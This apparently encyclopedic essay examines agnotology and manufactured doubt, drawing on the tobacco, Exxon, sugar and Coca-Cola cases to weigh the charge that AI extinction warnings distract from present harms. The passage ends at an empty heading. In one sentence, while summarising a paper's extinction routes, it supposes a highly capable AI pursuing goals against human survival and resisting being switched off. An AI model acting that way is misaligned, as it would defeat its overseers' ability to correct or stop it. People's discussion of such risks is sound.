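# Agnotology, manufactured doubt and the charge that AI extinction warnings distract from present harms

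## Agnotology and the dispute over AI extinction warnings

Agnotology studies how ignorance arises, whom it serves, and how people produce and maintain it, sometimes on purpose. Its best-known cases are the cigarette industry's decades of telling smokers that nobody had proved the harm, and the later campaign against climate science. Both sides of the dispute over AI extinction warnings now use those cases. Some of the scientists and executives who build AI warn that it could wipe out humanity. Critics reply that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, and some of them liken this to the cigarette makers' methods. People who take the warnings seriously have made the same comparison about the AI industry.

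### The word and its three senses

Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford University, wanted a name for the study of ignorance as something with a history, which people make and can unmake. In 1992 he asked the linguist Iain Boal for one, and Boal coined "agnotology" that spring. Proctor tells the story in a postscript to the opening chapter of *Agnotology* (2008), which he edited with the historian Londa Schiebinger. Boal combined the Greek root for knowing with a negating *a-* and *-ology*. An earlier spelling, "agnatology", was dropped after biologists complained that it suggested the study of jawless (agnathic) fish and others pointed out that "agnate" already means a relative.

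Some accounts give a later date. World Wide Words, a website on the history of English vocabulary, credits Proctor with coining the word and traces its earliest appearance in print to his 1995 book on the politics of cancer. Both dates can be right, since Boal coined the word in 1992 and Proctor put it into print three years later.

Proctor's chapter divides ignorance into three kinds, which he calls a "somewhat arbitrary" division. The simplest is what nobody has found out yet, such as how life began. No one has hidden the answer. Proctor calls this ignorance as a "native state" and remarks that scientists are rather fond of it, since gaps in knowledge give them reasons to apply for grants.

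People also fail to know things because their attention was elsewhere. European colonisers brought home the potato, and quinine for malaria, but not local women's knowledge of the peacock flower, which could end a pregnancy. European governments wanted larger populations and had no use for that knowledge. Schiebinger studied this case, and Proctor thinks it possible that nobody decided to suppress the knowledge. He quotes the critic Kenneth Burke: "a focus upon object A involves a neglect of object B". Knowledge neglected in this way can be lost permanently.

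Finally, people create ignorance as a strategy. The recipe for Coca-Cola is a mild example. The company keeps it in a vault in Atlanta, and reportedly only three or four people know it. Proctor's serious example is the cigarette makers, who kept their own secrets and also set out to make everyone else unsure whether smoking was harmful.

Proctor argues that some ignorance is worth having, such as privacy and a jury's lack of prior knowledge about a case. Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, include this "virtuous" ignorance among the kinds that science produces, along with deliberately produced ignorance and the unintended ignorance that results from researchers' choices of what to study. *Agnotological Challenges*, a paper on how to detect the production of ignorance in science, reserves the term "agnotological" for ignorance that somebody actively creates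 and preserves. Calling something agnotological in this narrower sense therefore accuses someone. Proctor's wider sense suits the AI dispute better, since people disagree about whether anybody is acting on purpose.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

In the philosophical literature, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or something comparably final, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. In arguments about AI the phrase mostly means extinction, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it that way. The paper describes two routes to extinction. Someone could use AI, deliberately or by accident, to produce a pathogen or chemical weapon of unprecedented reach. Or an AI system far more capable than people could pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist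 being switched off. The paper also criticises writers, with examples from both sides, for using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, since a disaster that killed a million people would be catastrophic without threatening the species.

Present harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as hiring or lending systems that treat one group worse than another, automated decisions that nobody can appeal, fake images of real people, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs.

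The best-known extinction warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. No leader of Meta had signed. In a preamble, the Center said it had kept the text short because people find it hard to speak up about the gravest risks, and because it wanted to show how many experts and public figures shared the concern.

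Those twenty-two words don't mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does. In it, the organisers call it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, lists malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. Malicious use is also one of the two routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe, so present and future harms are not sharply separated. Someone who read only the sentence could easily form a different idea of the signatories' priorities from someone who read the release. Reporters had good reason to lead with so short a sentence. The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed it whole and noted that the preamble was more than twice as long.

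The distraction charge is the claim that talk of AI extinction takes attention, laws or money away from present harms. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, among others, have made it. The counter-charge is that industry steers attention away from extinction risk, or manufactures doubt about it by deliberately creating or exaggerating uncertainty to delay action.

The counter-charge seems to fit past corporate behaviour better. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. A chief executive who signs a warning that his own product might end humanity is doing something much more unusual, which can be read as candour or as a feint. Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction charge largely unsupported. They are not neutral, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling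 for a six-month pause in AI development.

### Two loose camps

Most researchers in the dispute come from one of two communities, AI ethics and AI safety, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) outline in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers ask whom present-day systems hurt, whose values shaped them and who should be held responsible for the harm. AI safety goes back to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more intelligent than people, and its researchers try to keep such systems under human control. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has strongly influenced AI safety and treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority.

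The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are a poor guide to what any one person thinks about extinction. Much AI safety research studies how models handle noisy data or hostile inputs, and it would matter just as much if extinction were impossible. The two fields also rarely attack each other in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research, and had a language model score how directly each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 32 papers, 1.48 per cent of the ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of the safety papers, rejected the other field's framing outright.

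The model's scores are rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed with the model only moderately. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for how far a paper combined the two fields. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so part of the final agreement is due to the model's influence on them. Still, errors of that size could hardly turn 32 papers into a large share of the total. Open confrontation is uncommon in research papers, and Swoboda and colleagues likewise found that the case against extinction warnings had appeared mainly in the press, on blogs and on social media.

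Some people work on both sets of problems, but they are hard to count. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one field. Yet they classed 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as "mixed", partly because of how they sorted them. They counted words from a list of safety terms and a list of ethics terms, and a single match from the other list was enough to make an author mixed. The 51 per cent therefore includes people who once used a term from the neighbouring field as well as people who work seriously in both.

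Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and now argues, with Bálint Gyevnár, that the fields of AI safety and AI ethics should work together on problems both already study, such as opaque systems, results that can't be reproduced and weak governance.

### Intent and effect

Arguments about distraction often confuse whether anybody intends to distract with whether distraction happens. Evidence of intent would include internal memos, payments and lobbying records. Evidence of the effect would have to show that attention to one problem reduced the attention or money another received, compared with what would otherwise have happened. This reduction is displacement, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

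The peacock flower shows how distraction can happen without a plot. A scientist who sincerely fears extinction might give a hundred interviews about it, and newspapers might run fewer stories on biased software as a result. Deliberate distraction can also fail. A company might pay for extinction talk in the hope of diverting legislators, who then regulate deepfakes anyway. Cigarette makers have even tried claiming such a failure as a defence, which Proctor summarises as "yes, we lied, but nobody believed us".

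In *Agnotology in Action*, a published conversation, Proctor and the historian of physics Peter Galison differed slightly on how much intent should count when discussing the campaign to teach "intelligent design" in American schools. Galison suggested paying more attention to the structure of an argument (there is always doubt, so there is always more research to do, so nobody may act yet) than to whether the person making it is sincere or cynical. Proctor still wanted to consider intent because it separates degrees of honesty and dishonesty, with self-deception somewhere in between.

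A legislature deciding how to divide its time needs to know whether AI extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, whatever the motives behind them. Motives matter more to a voter deciding which expert to trust, but they are hard to infer from any single publication. Proctor says that in the tobacco case, the intent became clear only when historians examined the funded research as a whole, with the help of the industry's secret documents. One speech by one AI executive is therefore weak evidence for or against an intent to distract.

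The effects of extinction talk are also hard to establish. For each supposed consequence, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurred, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it took anything away from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, and critics have blamed extinction talk for contributing to the rise. Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. They add that more money could pay for work on current problems as well as future ones. Burke's remark about objects A and B does not settle the question, because it holds for one person looking at one thing at a time, while a newspaper can hire another reporter and a parliament can set up another committee.

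Whether AI could cause extinction is a separate question. Cigarette makers paid for a good deal of sound biology, and their motives did not make it less sound. A chief executive who warns of extinction for selfish reasons might be right, and so might people a company pays to dismiss the warning. The experts are of little help, because assessments by leading figures such as Hinton and Yann LeCun differ so much that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one set must be fundamentally wrong.

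Losing some attention to present harms may be justified if the extinction risk is serious, but not if it is negligible. The size of the risk also matters to the counter-charge that AI companies manufacture doubt about it. Cigarette makers manufactured doubt about a danger for which the evidence was already strong. To accuse an AI company of the same thing, a critic has to show both that the company profits from doubt and that the evidence for extinction risk is better than the company lets on.

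## What the tobacco and climate documents proved

The charge that cigarette makers manufactured doubt rests largely on their own documents, which a judge examined in a nine-month trial. A similar charge against oil companies also rests on company documents, but historians and journalists assembled most of the evidence. These two cases are the usual standard for the evidence an accuser needs to show that someone manufactured doubt, rather than guess at their motives.

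### The cigarette makers' "open question"

In mid-December 1953 the heads of almost every large American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, after the press had reported on two studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December. Trinity College's *Fake News* puts it on the 14th and the executives' meeting with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton on the next day, which may explain the different dates.

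The rival tobacco companies agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as less risky than one another's. Hill & Knowlton's planning memo, as quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), ruled out any claim that filters or toasting made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". John Hill, the firm's president, advised against simply denying the danger, because the public would attribute that to self-interest. According to Tobacco Tactics, in *Hill & Knowlton*, he wanted the companies to call for more science and to create and publicize a major scientific controversy.

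The result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran on 4 January 1954 in 448 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. An archived copy, headed *TIRC Announced*, contains the text. The companies admitted that doctors of professional standing had done the worrying experiments on mice. But they said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities didn't agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

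In 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. But a lawyer for the industry later recalled that many of its officials expected the link to be disproved. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Kessler found that scientists had not yet reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964. Taken alone, the Frank Statement might have been wishful thinking by worried businessmen.

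That excuse became much weaker over the next few years. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist talked to leading researchers in the United States and Canada, inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report settled the matter for most scientists. The companies went on publicly calling it an open question for more than forty years.

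### Research on everything except cigarettes

The Frank Statement also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Proctor told Galison in the conversation quoted above that the council spent $450 million between 1954 and the 1990s, and that this funding produced more than 7,000 papers. Most of the money went to virology, genetics, immunology and other basic science. At least ten scientists funded by the council went on to win Nobel Prizes. Proctor calls this "distraction science" or "red herring research". It is the classic case of industrial distraction, which means funding or publicising accurate research to draw attention away from the harm an industry causes.

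The grants gave the companies an answer to accusations of indifference. They also kept the question open, since a company still paying for research could say it was unsettled. The council's scientists were mostly free to publish what they liked, but there was bias in which questions got funded. In 1960 Clarence Cook Little, the first chairman of the committee's scientific board, testified that it had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke, on the ground that nobody had proved the smoke carcinogenic. When researchers surveyed the council's grantees in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

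Some grants went to research on other causes of lung disease, such as radon, carpet fumes and exposure at work. These are real hazards, and a study of radon in homes may be excellent, but many such studies together can make the main cause of lung cancer seem uncertain. Galison points out that smoking causes about 90 per cent of lung cancers, so a long list of other causes can leave people more ignorant than they were, even if every item on it is true. Hill & Knowlton used the same trick in a newsletter item headed "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", which is quoted in the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo, David Lipsky's history of climate denial. Some nuns presumably did get lung cancer, but smoking can cause the disease without causing every case, just as drunk driving causes some road deaths but not all of them.

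Company lawyers directed a smaller stream of money, through the council's "special projects" and a set of separate accounts, to research likely to produce favourable results and friendly witnesses. This came closer to buying the answer than the grants for basic biology did. The U.S. Department of Justice, summarising the trial findings in its brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, noted that the companies cited these scientists as disinterested without disclosing who had paid them.

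### The memos and how they got out

The most quoted line in the tobacco documents comes from a 1969 memo in the files of Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company. "Doubt is our product," its unnamed author wrote, "since it is the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. The fuller text in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* shows that the memo was a pitch for advertisements with defensive editorial copy. The author added that once a controversy existed, the industry would have an opportunity to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". That could be cynicism, or the author may have believed the industry's side of the story. The memo is strong evidence of an intent to create doubt, but rather weak evidence that its author knew cigarettes killed people.

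In 1970 Philip Morris's director of research wrote that the industry was interested in evidence it believed denied the allegation against smoking. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity body, described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He called this a "holding strategy", according to extracts in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*. The Institute's head of public relations, William Kloepfer, warned its president that the industry's basic position was open to the charge that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

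None of these people expected outsiders to read what they wrote. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole a set of papers, and lawyers passed them to Congress. A sender calling himself "Mr. Butts" posted a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. In July 1995 the medical journal JAMA printed a series of papers on the documents, introduced by *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Lawsuits later forced the release of many more industry documents, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million. Critics can no longer be accused of relying on a few stolen pages, and anyone who thinks the famous lines are unrepresentative can check the archive.

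### The racketeering judgment

In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which allows civil suits against a group that runs a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. The trial began in September 2004 and included 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in more than 4,000 findings of fact, that the companies had schemed to deceive smokers about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to the young, and had suppressed research and destroyed documents. The government failed to prove some of its claims, including that the companies had deliberately held back less hazardous designs.

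The companies' best argument, which any honest sceptic would also make, was that their statements were opinions on ongoing scientific disputes and that nobody had found any individual who said something he believed to be false. R.J. Reynolds (2010) made this argument when it asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The appeal judges had already addressed both points in 2009. They doubted that a court could find a company guilty of fraud by combining what different employees knew. Somebody who made or approved the statement had to have the guilty state of mind. But judges may infer that state of mind when a company's research reaches a result, its staff accept it in memos, and a senior executive then tells the public the opposite. In a 1971 television interview, Joseph Cullman, president of Philip Morris, denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his vice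 president for research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

Secondhand smoke was a harder test of the argument, because scientists reached no consensus on it until 1986. The companies said they could hardly have lied about something experts still disputed. The Court of Appeals replied that the question was what the companies knew. When a 1981 study linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, the Tobacco Institute announced that the study contained a statistical error. Industry consultants told three of the defendants that the Institute knew the study was correct and had no such error. So a company can be guilty of manufacturing doubt before a question is settled, and a company that sincerely doesn't believe the evidence can be innocent even afterward.

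The companies never showed that the judge had got her facts wrong. Their lawyer told the appeal court that they hadn't challenged "any fact finding", though they didn't agree with the findings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The penalties were small because an earlier ruling had stopped the government from taking back past profits, but the judge did order the companies to publish corrections. These ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

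### What Exxon's scientists projected

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway connected the two industries in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The book focuses on a few eminent physicists, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Seitz managed a medical research programme for R.J. Reynolds and later helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science. The overlap explains how the method could pass from one industry to the other, but it doesn't show what any oil company knew. To learn that, researchers again needed company papers.

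Exxon had studied the climate seriously. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, warned senior managers that burning fossil fuels was probably changing the climate, and within two years the company had fitted out a tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. In 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran one of its research laboratories, wrote to a colleague that there was now a clear scientific consensus that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. Yet in 1997 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, told an oil congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years before, and in 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

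Journalists at InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times published much of ExxonMobil's internal record in 2015. The company accused the reporters of picking out the damaging parts and invited the public to read all the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017). They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: internal papers, scientific publications and paid, editorial-style advertisements ("advertorials") in The New York Times. They coded each for its position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, serious, and solvable, making allowance for doubt that was reasonable at the time. Of the peer-reviewed papers that took a position, 83 per cent accepted that climate change was real and human-caused, as did 80 per cent of the internal documents. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed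 doubt.

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis, who objected that Supran and Oreskes had done the coding themselves and had mixed up two companies, since Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999 and most of the early advertorials were Mobil's. The second objection is a good one, because a contradiction between Exxon's scientists and Mobil's advertisers doesn't make either company hypocritical. Supran and Oreskes answered in 2020 with a larger set of advertorials, sorted by company, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged firm had each misled the public.

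The later study by Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), compared numerical forecasts with measured temperatures, so its findings depend much less on how texts are interpreted. It tested every warming projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003. One test compared predicted and observed warming over time, and the other also adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched the academic and government models of the period. On a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast, the projections averaged 72 per cent, while those the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored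 between 38 and 66 per cent.

This shows that Exxon's scientists were good at their jobs, but not that Raymond believed them. Their findings weren't much of a secret either, since they published in ordinary journals and other people's models gave the same answer. The cigarette companies, by contrast, understood better than outside scientists how smokers of "light" brands puff harder to get their nicotine, and kept that to themselves. Exxon's offence, if the studies are right, was to pay for advertisements that contradicted what its own experts accepted. No trial tested that claim in the way Kessler's tested the tobacco evidence. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil and lost in 2019, but that case was about whether the company had misled investors over how it accounted for future climate rules.

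### From denial to delay

Outright denial became harder to sustain as the evidence accumulated, and both industries turned to other arguments. William Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of Climate Delay*, sorted the newer climate arguments into four groups: passing responsibility to others ("what about China?"), promoting solutions that change very little, dwelling on the costs of acting, and declaring that it's too late. A person can make any of these arguments while fully accepting the climate science.

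Supran and Oreskes traced the change inside ExxonMobil in *Rhetoric and Frame Analysis of ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2021). They used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 company documents, then read the advertorials closely. The advertorials emphasized climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy, presenting warming as something customers cause by using energy that the company merely supplies. Supran and Oreskes compare this to the cigarette makers' defense in court. After decades of insisting that nobody had proved the danger of smoking, the companies' lawyers began to argue that the danger had always been common knowledge, so smokers had only themselves to blame. Proctor comments that "first they falsify science, now they falsify history".

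Arguments for delaying climate action are often partly true and mostly about values. Drivers do burn the petrol, for example, and a rich country's politicians may sincerely think a carbon tax is too expensive. Comparing private projections with public denials therefore can't show that these arguments were manufactured. Showing that requires evidence of the purpose behind them.

### The standard of proof

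Together, these cases provide four tests for a claim that an industry has manufactured doubt: private knowledge that contradicts its public statements, traceable funding, a stated purpose, and a measurable effect on belief or law.

The main evidence against the cigarette makers in court was what they knew privately. Funding alone is much weaker evidence, and the appeal judges remarked that sellers of consumer products often secretly support favourable research without any intent to defraud. But the cigarette makers' efforts to hide their support counted against them. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to "hide" the industry's involvement, and a supposedly learned society called Indoor Air International ran its bills through a law firm. The climate funding is easier to trace. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, reported in 2007 that ExxonMobil had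 given nearly $16 million to 43 advocacy organisations between 1998 and 2005. Such groups would often have opposed climate regulation anyway, so the payments show whom the company helped but don't show that it invented their opinions.

A stated purpose removes much of that ambiguity. The climate counterpart of the "doubt" memo is a plan written in 1998 by a team that included an Exxon lobbyist. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, had convened the team. They defined victory as the moment when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science. By 1998 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had found a discernible human influence on the climate, so the planners wanted the public to be less sure than the scientists were.

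The effect was the hardest of the four to show, even for tobacco, though the industry was interested in measuring it. The *Tobacco Industry Project List appendix* (2015) describes "Project A", a 1967 Tobacco Institute plan for three television spots with opinion surveys before and after. The networks apparently refused the spots, and the Institute moved on to another scheme. In the Institute's own 1972 assessment, Panzer thought the strategy had worked in the courts and in politics, but that on public opinion "our situation has deteriorated and will continue to worsen".

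The polls partly support him. In January 1954, 41 per cent of people told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by September 1999 the figure was 92 per cent. That increase is surprising if the campaign of doubt succeeded. But belief might have risen faster without the campaign, and we can't observe what would have happened if the Frank Statement had never run. People who believe that smoking is harmful can also hold reassuring mistaken beliefs about it. In a 1970 study for R.J. Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers answered "true" or "don't know" when asked whether smoking in moderation was safe.

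Under fraud law, the tobacco companies' false statements only had to concern something that would matter to a reasonable buyer. The government never had to prove that anyone bought a packet because of them, and Judge Kessler therefore rejected the defence that nobody had believed the lies. That was sound law, but it means the most thorough investigation of manufactured doubt ever held did not measure the effect on belief, which is a problem for anyone who cites tobacco as proof that distraction works.

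The evidence on law is slightly better. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large UK-based tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew voluntary marketing codes didn't work and promoted them to avoid binding rules. British children still saw plenty of tobacco marketing under one such agreement. That fits the theory, though a government might have been slow to legislate anyway.

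In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of the Oregon petition, which Seitz had helped to promote. Its organisers say that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed it to dispute dangerous warming. About 2,000 Americans estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, before and after reading messages. People told that 97 per cent agree raised their estimates by about 20 points, and people who saw only the petition lowered theirs by about 9. Those who saw both hardly changed their estimates, so the petition cancelled almost all of the accurate figure's effect. The experiment covered one sitting and one message, and it measured what people thought scientists believe, not how they vote. Still, it measured the effect of manufactured doubt directly, and the tobacco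 archive contains no evidence as clean.

### Honest dissent

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think the hunt for manufactured doubt is itself dangerous. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that nobody can reliably identify the bad kind of dissent. Motives are hard to see, and someone paid by an oil company may still have found a real error. Breaking the rules of good science is also an unreliable test, because scientists argue about the rules, and dissenters who turn out to be right have often looked sloppy to their opponents. An accusation of manufacturing doubt can also frighten honest critics into silence. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think it misdiagnoses the public too, who may resist a policy because they distrust the experts or hold different values, not because a lobbyist has fooled them.

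In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that dissent does damage when four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably do serious harm, the dissenting research falls short of established standards, it tolerates risks to the public more readily than risks to producers, and those two sets of risks fall on different people. The test is useful because it does not depend on motive. But De Melo-Martín and Intemann are right that applying each condition takes judgement, and that the two sides of a live scientific argument will judge differently.

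I think the tobacco judgment avoids part of this difficulty. Kessler compared what particular executives had been told with what they then said in public, so she didn't have to sort good scientific papers from bad ones. A geneticist with a grant from the Council for Tobacco Research could be honest while the people funding the research were not. But the method only works with access to the internal files. Without them, an executive who lies about the evidence and a sceptic who has sincerely misread it will both say they are offering an opinion on an open question, as R.J. Reynolds did.

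### The sugar dispute

Historians have disputed whether the tobacco pattern fits the sugar industry. The industry set up its Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, eleven years before the cigarette makers set up their committee. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the committee hired Robert Hockett, the foundation's first scientific director, in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods that tobacco companies made famous. Hockett's move makes some borrowing likely but can't show how much.

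*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz, 2016) uses the Sugar Research Foundation's letters to reconstruct the foundation's role in a review that three Harvard nutritionists published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1967. The foundation paid them $6,500, roughly $50,000 in 2016 money, set the review's objective, supplied articles and saw drafts. The review blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar and did not disclose the foundation's funding. A foundation executive told one of the reviewers that the work was "quite what we had in mind".

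In *Was There Ever Really a "Sugar Conspiracy"?* (2018), David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied that food companies routinely paid for nutrition research in the 1960s and that journals didn't yet expect authors to disclose it. The Harvard researchers already thought that fat was the main culprit, as did many scientists who took no money from the sugar industry. On this reading, the foundation paid people to write what they already believed, and historians who read the letters with tobacco in mind saw a plot.

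The letters show that the foundation paid for the review with a purpose in mind. They don't show that it privately knew sugar caused heart disease, which nobody knew in 1965. Nobody has measured the review's effect on medical opinion or diets. In a 2017 paper, Kearns, Dorie Apollonio and Glantz described a case closer to the tobacco pattern, a rat study that the foundation had funded from 1968. Early results suggested that sugar might raise blood fats and might be linked to bladder cancer. The foundation stopped paying before the work was finished, and the results were never published. The Sugar Association, the foundation's successor, said the study had run late and over budget during a reorganisation.

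## Models of how accurate research can mislead

Much of the research funded by the cigarette and sugar industries was sound, so lying can't fully explain how it might have misled people. In *Industrial Distraction*, the philosophers of science O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) use probability models to show that true findings can push even a perfectly rational learner away from the truth if somebody chooses which ones the learner hears. A company can publicise another cause of the harm its product does, a remedy that doesn't work, or the unwelcome effects of a policy that would restrict the product. Their main example of publicising another cause is Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise.

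### Coca-Cola and exercise

By 2014 many studies tied sugary drinks to weight gain, diabetes and heart disease, and governments were increasingly interested in regulating them. Coca-Cola could hardly deny the link, but lack of exercise also contributes to obesity, and the company had long promoted "energy balance", the idea that people should burn off the calories they take in. From 2012 Rhona Applebaum, its chief health and science officer, worked with academics to set up the Global Energy Balance Network, a non-profit that promoted this idea.

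The network called Coca-Cola's money an "unrestricted gift" and denied that the company had any input into its activities. Choi (2015) read the emails between the two and reported for the Associated Press, in *Emails reveal Coke's role in anti-obesity group*, that Coca-Cola had given $1.5 million, helped to pick the network's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested articles for its website. James Hill, the network's president and a professor at the University of Colorado, had told a Coca-Cola executive that he wanted to help the company "avoid the image of being a problem in peoples' lives". Hill told Choi that Coca-Cola had advised on the network's structure, on the understanding that the company would be "hands off". Coca-Cola's chief executive, Muhtar Kent, admitted that the company had not been open enough about its role.

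The purpose is clearest in the proposal that Applebaum sent to a few academics in July 2014. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) quotes it at length. Coca-Cola wanted a "weapon" in a "growing war between the public health community and private industry". The network would be an "honest broker" that would "change the conversation" about obesity. It would put forward alternative solutions instead of attacking people who wanted to tax soft drinks, and would promote practices effective "in terms of both policy and profit". The quoted words are Coca-Cola's, but one of the paper's five co-authors, Gary Ruskin, works for US Right to Know, the campaigning group that obtained the proposal, and that may have affected which passages they picked.

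By the tests from the tobacco case, this is good evidence of funding and of a stated purpose, but weaker evidence of private knowledge. No executive accepts that soft drinks make people fat in the emails that Choi or Barlow and colleagues quote. The network's members also made some false statements. One leading member claimed there was "really virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity. Bodies funded by the alcohol industry seem to have used a similar mix of methods. *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari* summarises an analysis of 27 such organisations, some of which denied that alcohol causes cancer or misstated the risk, while others steered discussion towards other matters.

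Most of Coca-Cola's money went to ordinary research. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, searched the funding statements of published papers and found 389 articles from 2008 to 2016 that acknowledged money from the company. Physical activity research received most of the support. After the scandal the company published lists of the researchers it had funded, but only 42 of the 907 authors that Serôdio and colleagues identified were on them. Some of that gap is innocent, because not every co-author holds the grant. But 152 of the articles had no author on the lists.

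Conferences also let the company choose the subject without choosing the conclusions. According to *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers*, a $100,000 donation to a 2012 congress on physical activity came with two panels, on sedentary behaviour and the future of physical activity policy. Applebaum wrote that the company had no part in designing them "other than suggesting a topic area". Suggesting the topic is enough to distract, because speakers can give their honest views on sedentary behaviour while the discussion stays away from sugar.

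Ruskin recalls in Environmental Health News' *Coca-Cola's "war" with the public health community* that the network collapsed after the press exposed it. The University of Colorado returned $1 million. None of these studies measured whether the campaign made anyone less worried about soft drinks, but O'Connor and Freeborn's model shows how it could have.

### How a second cause weakens belief in the first

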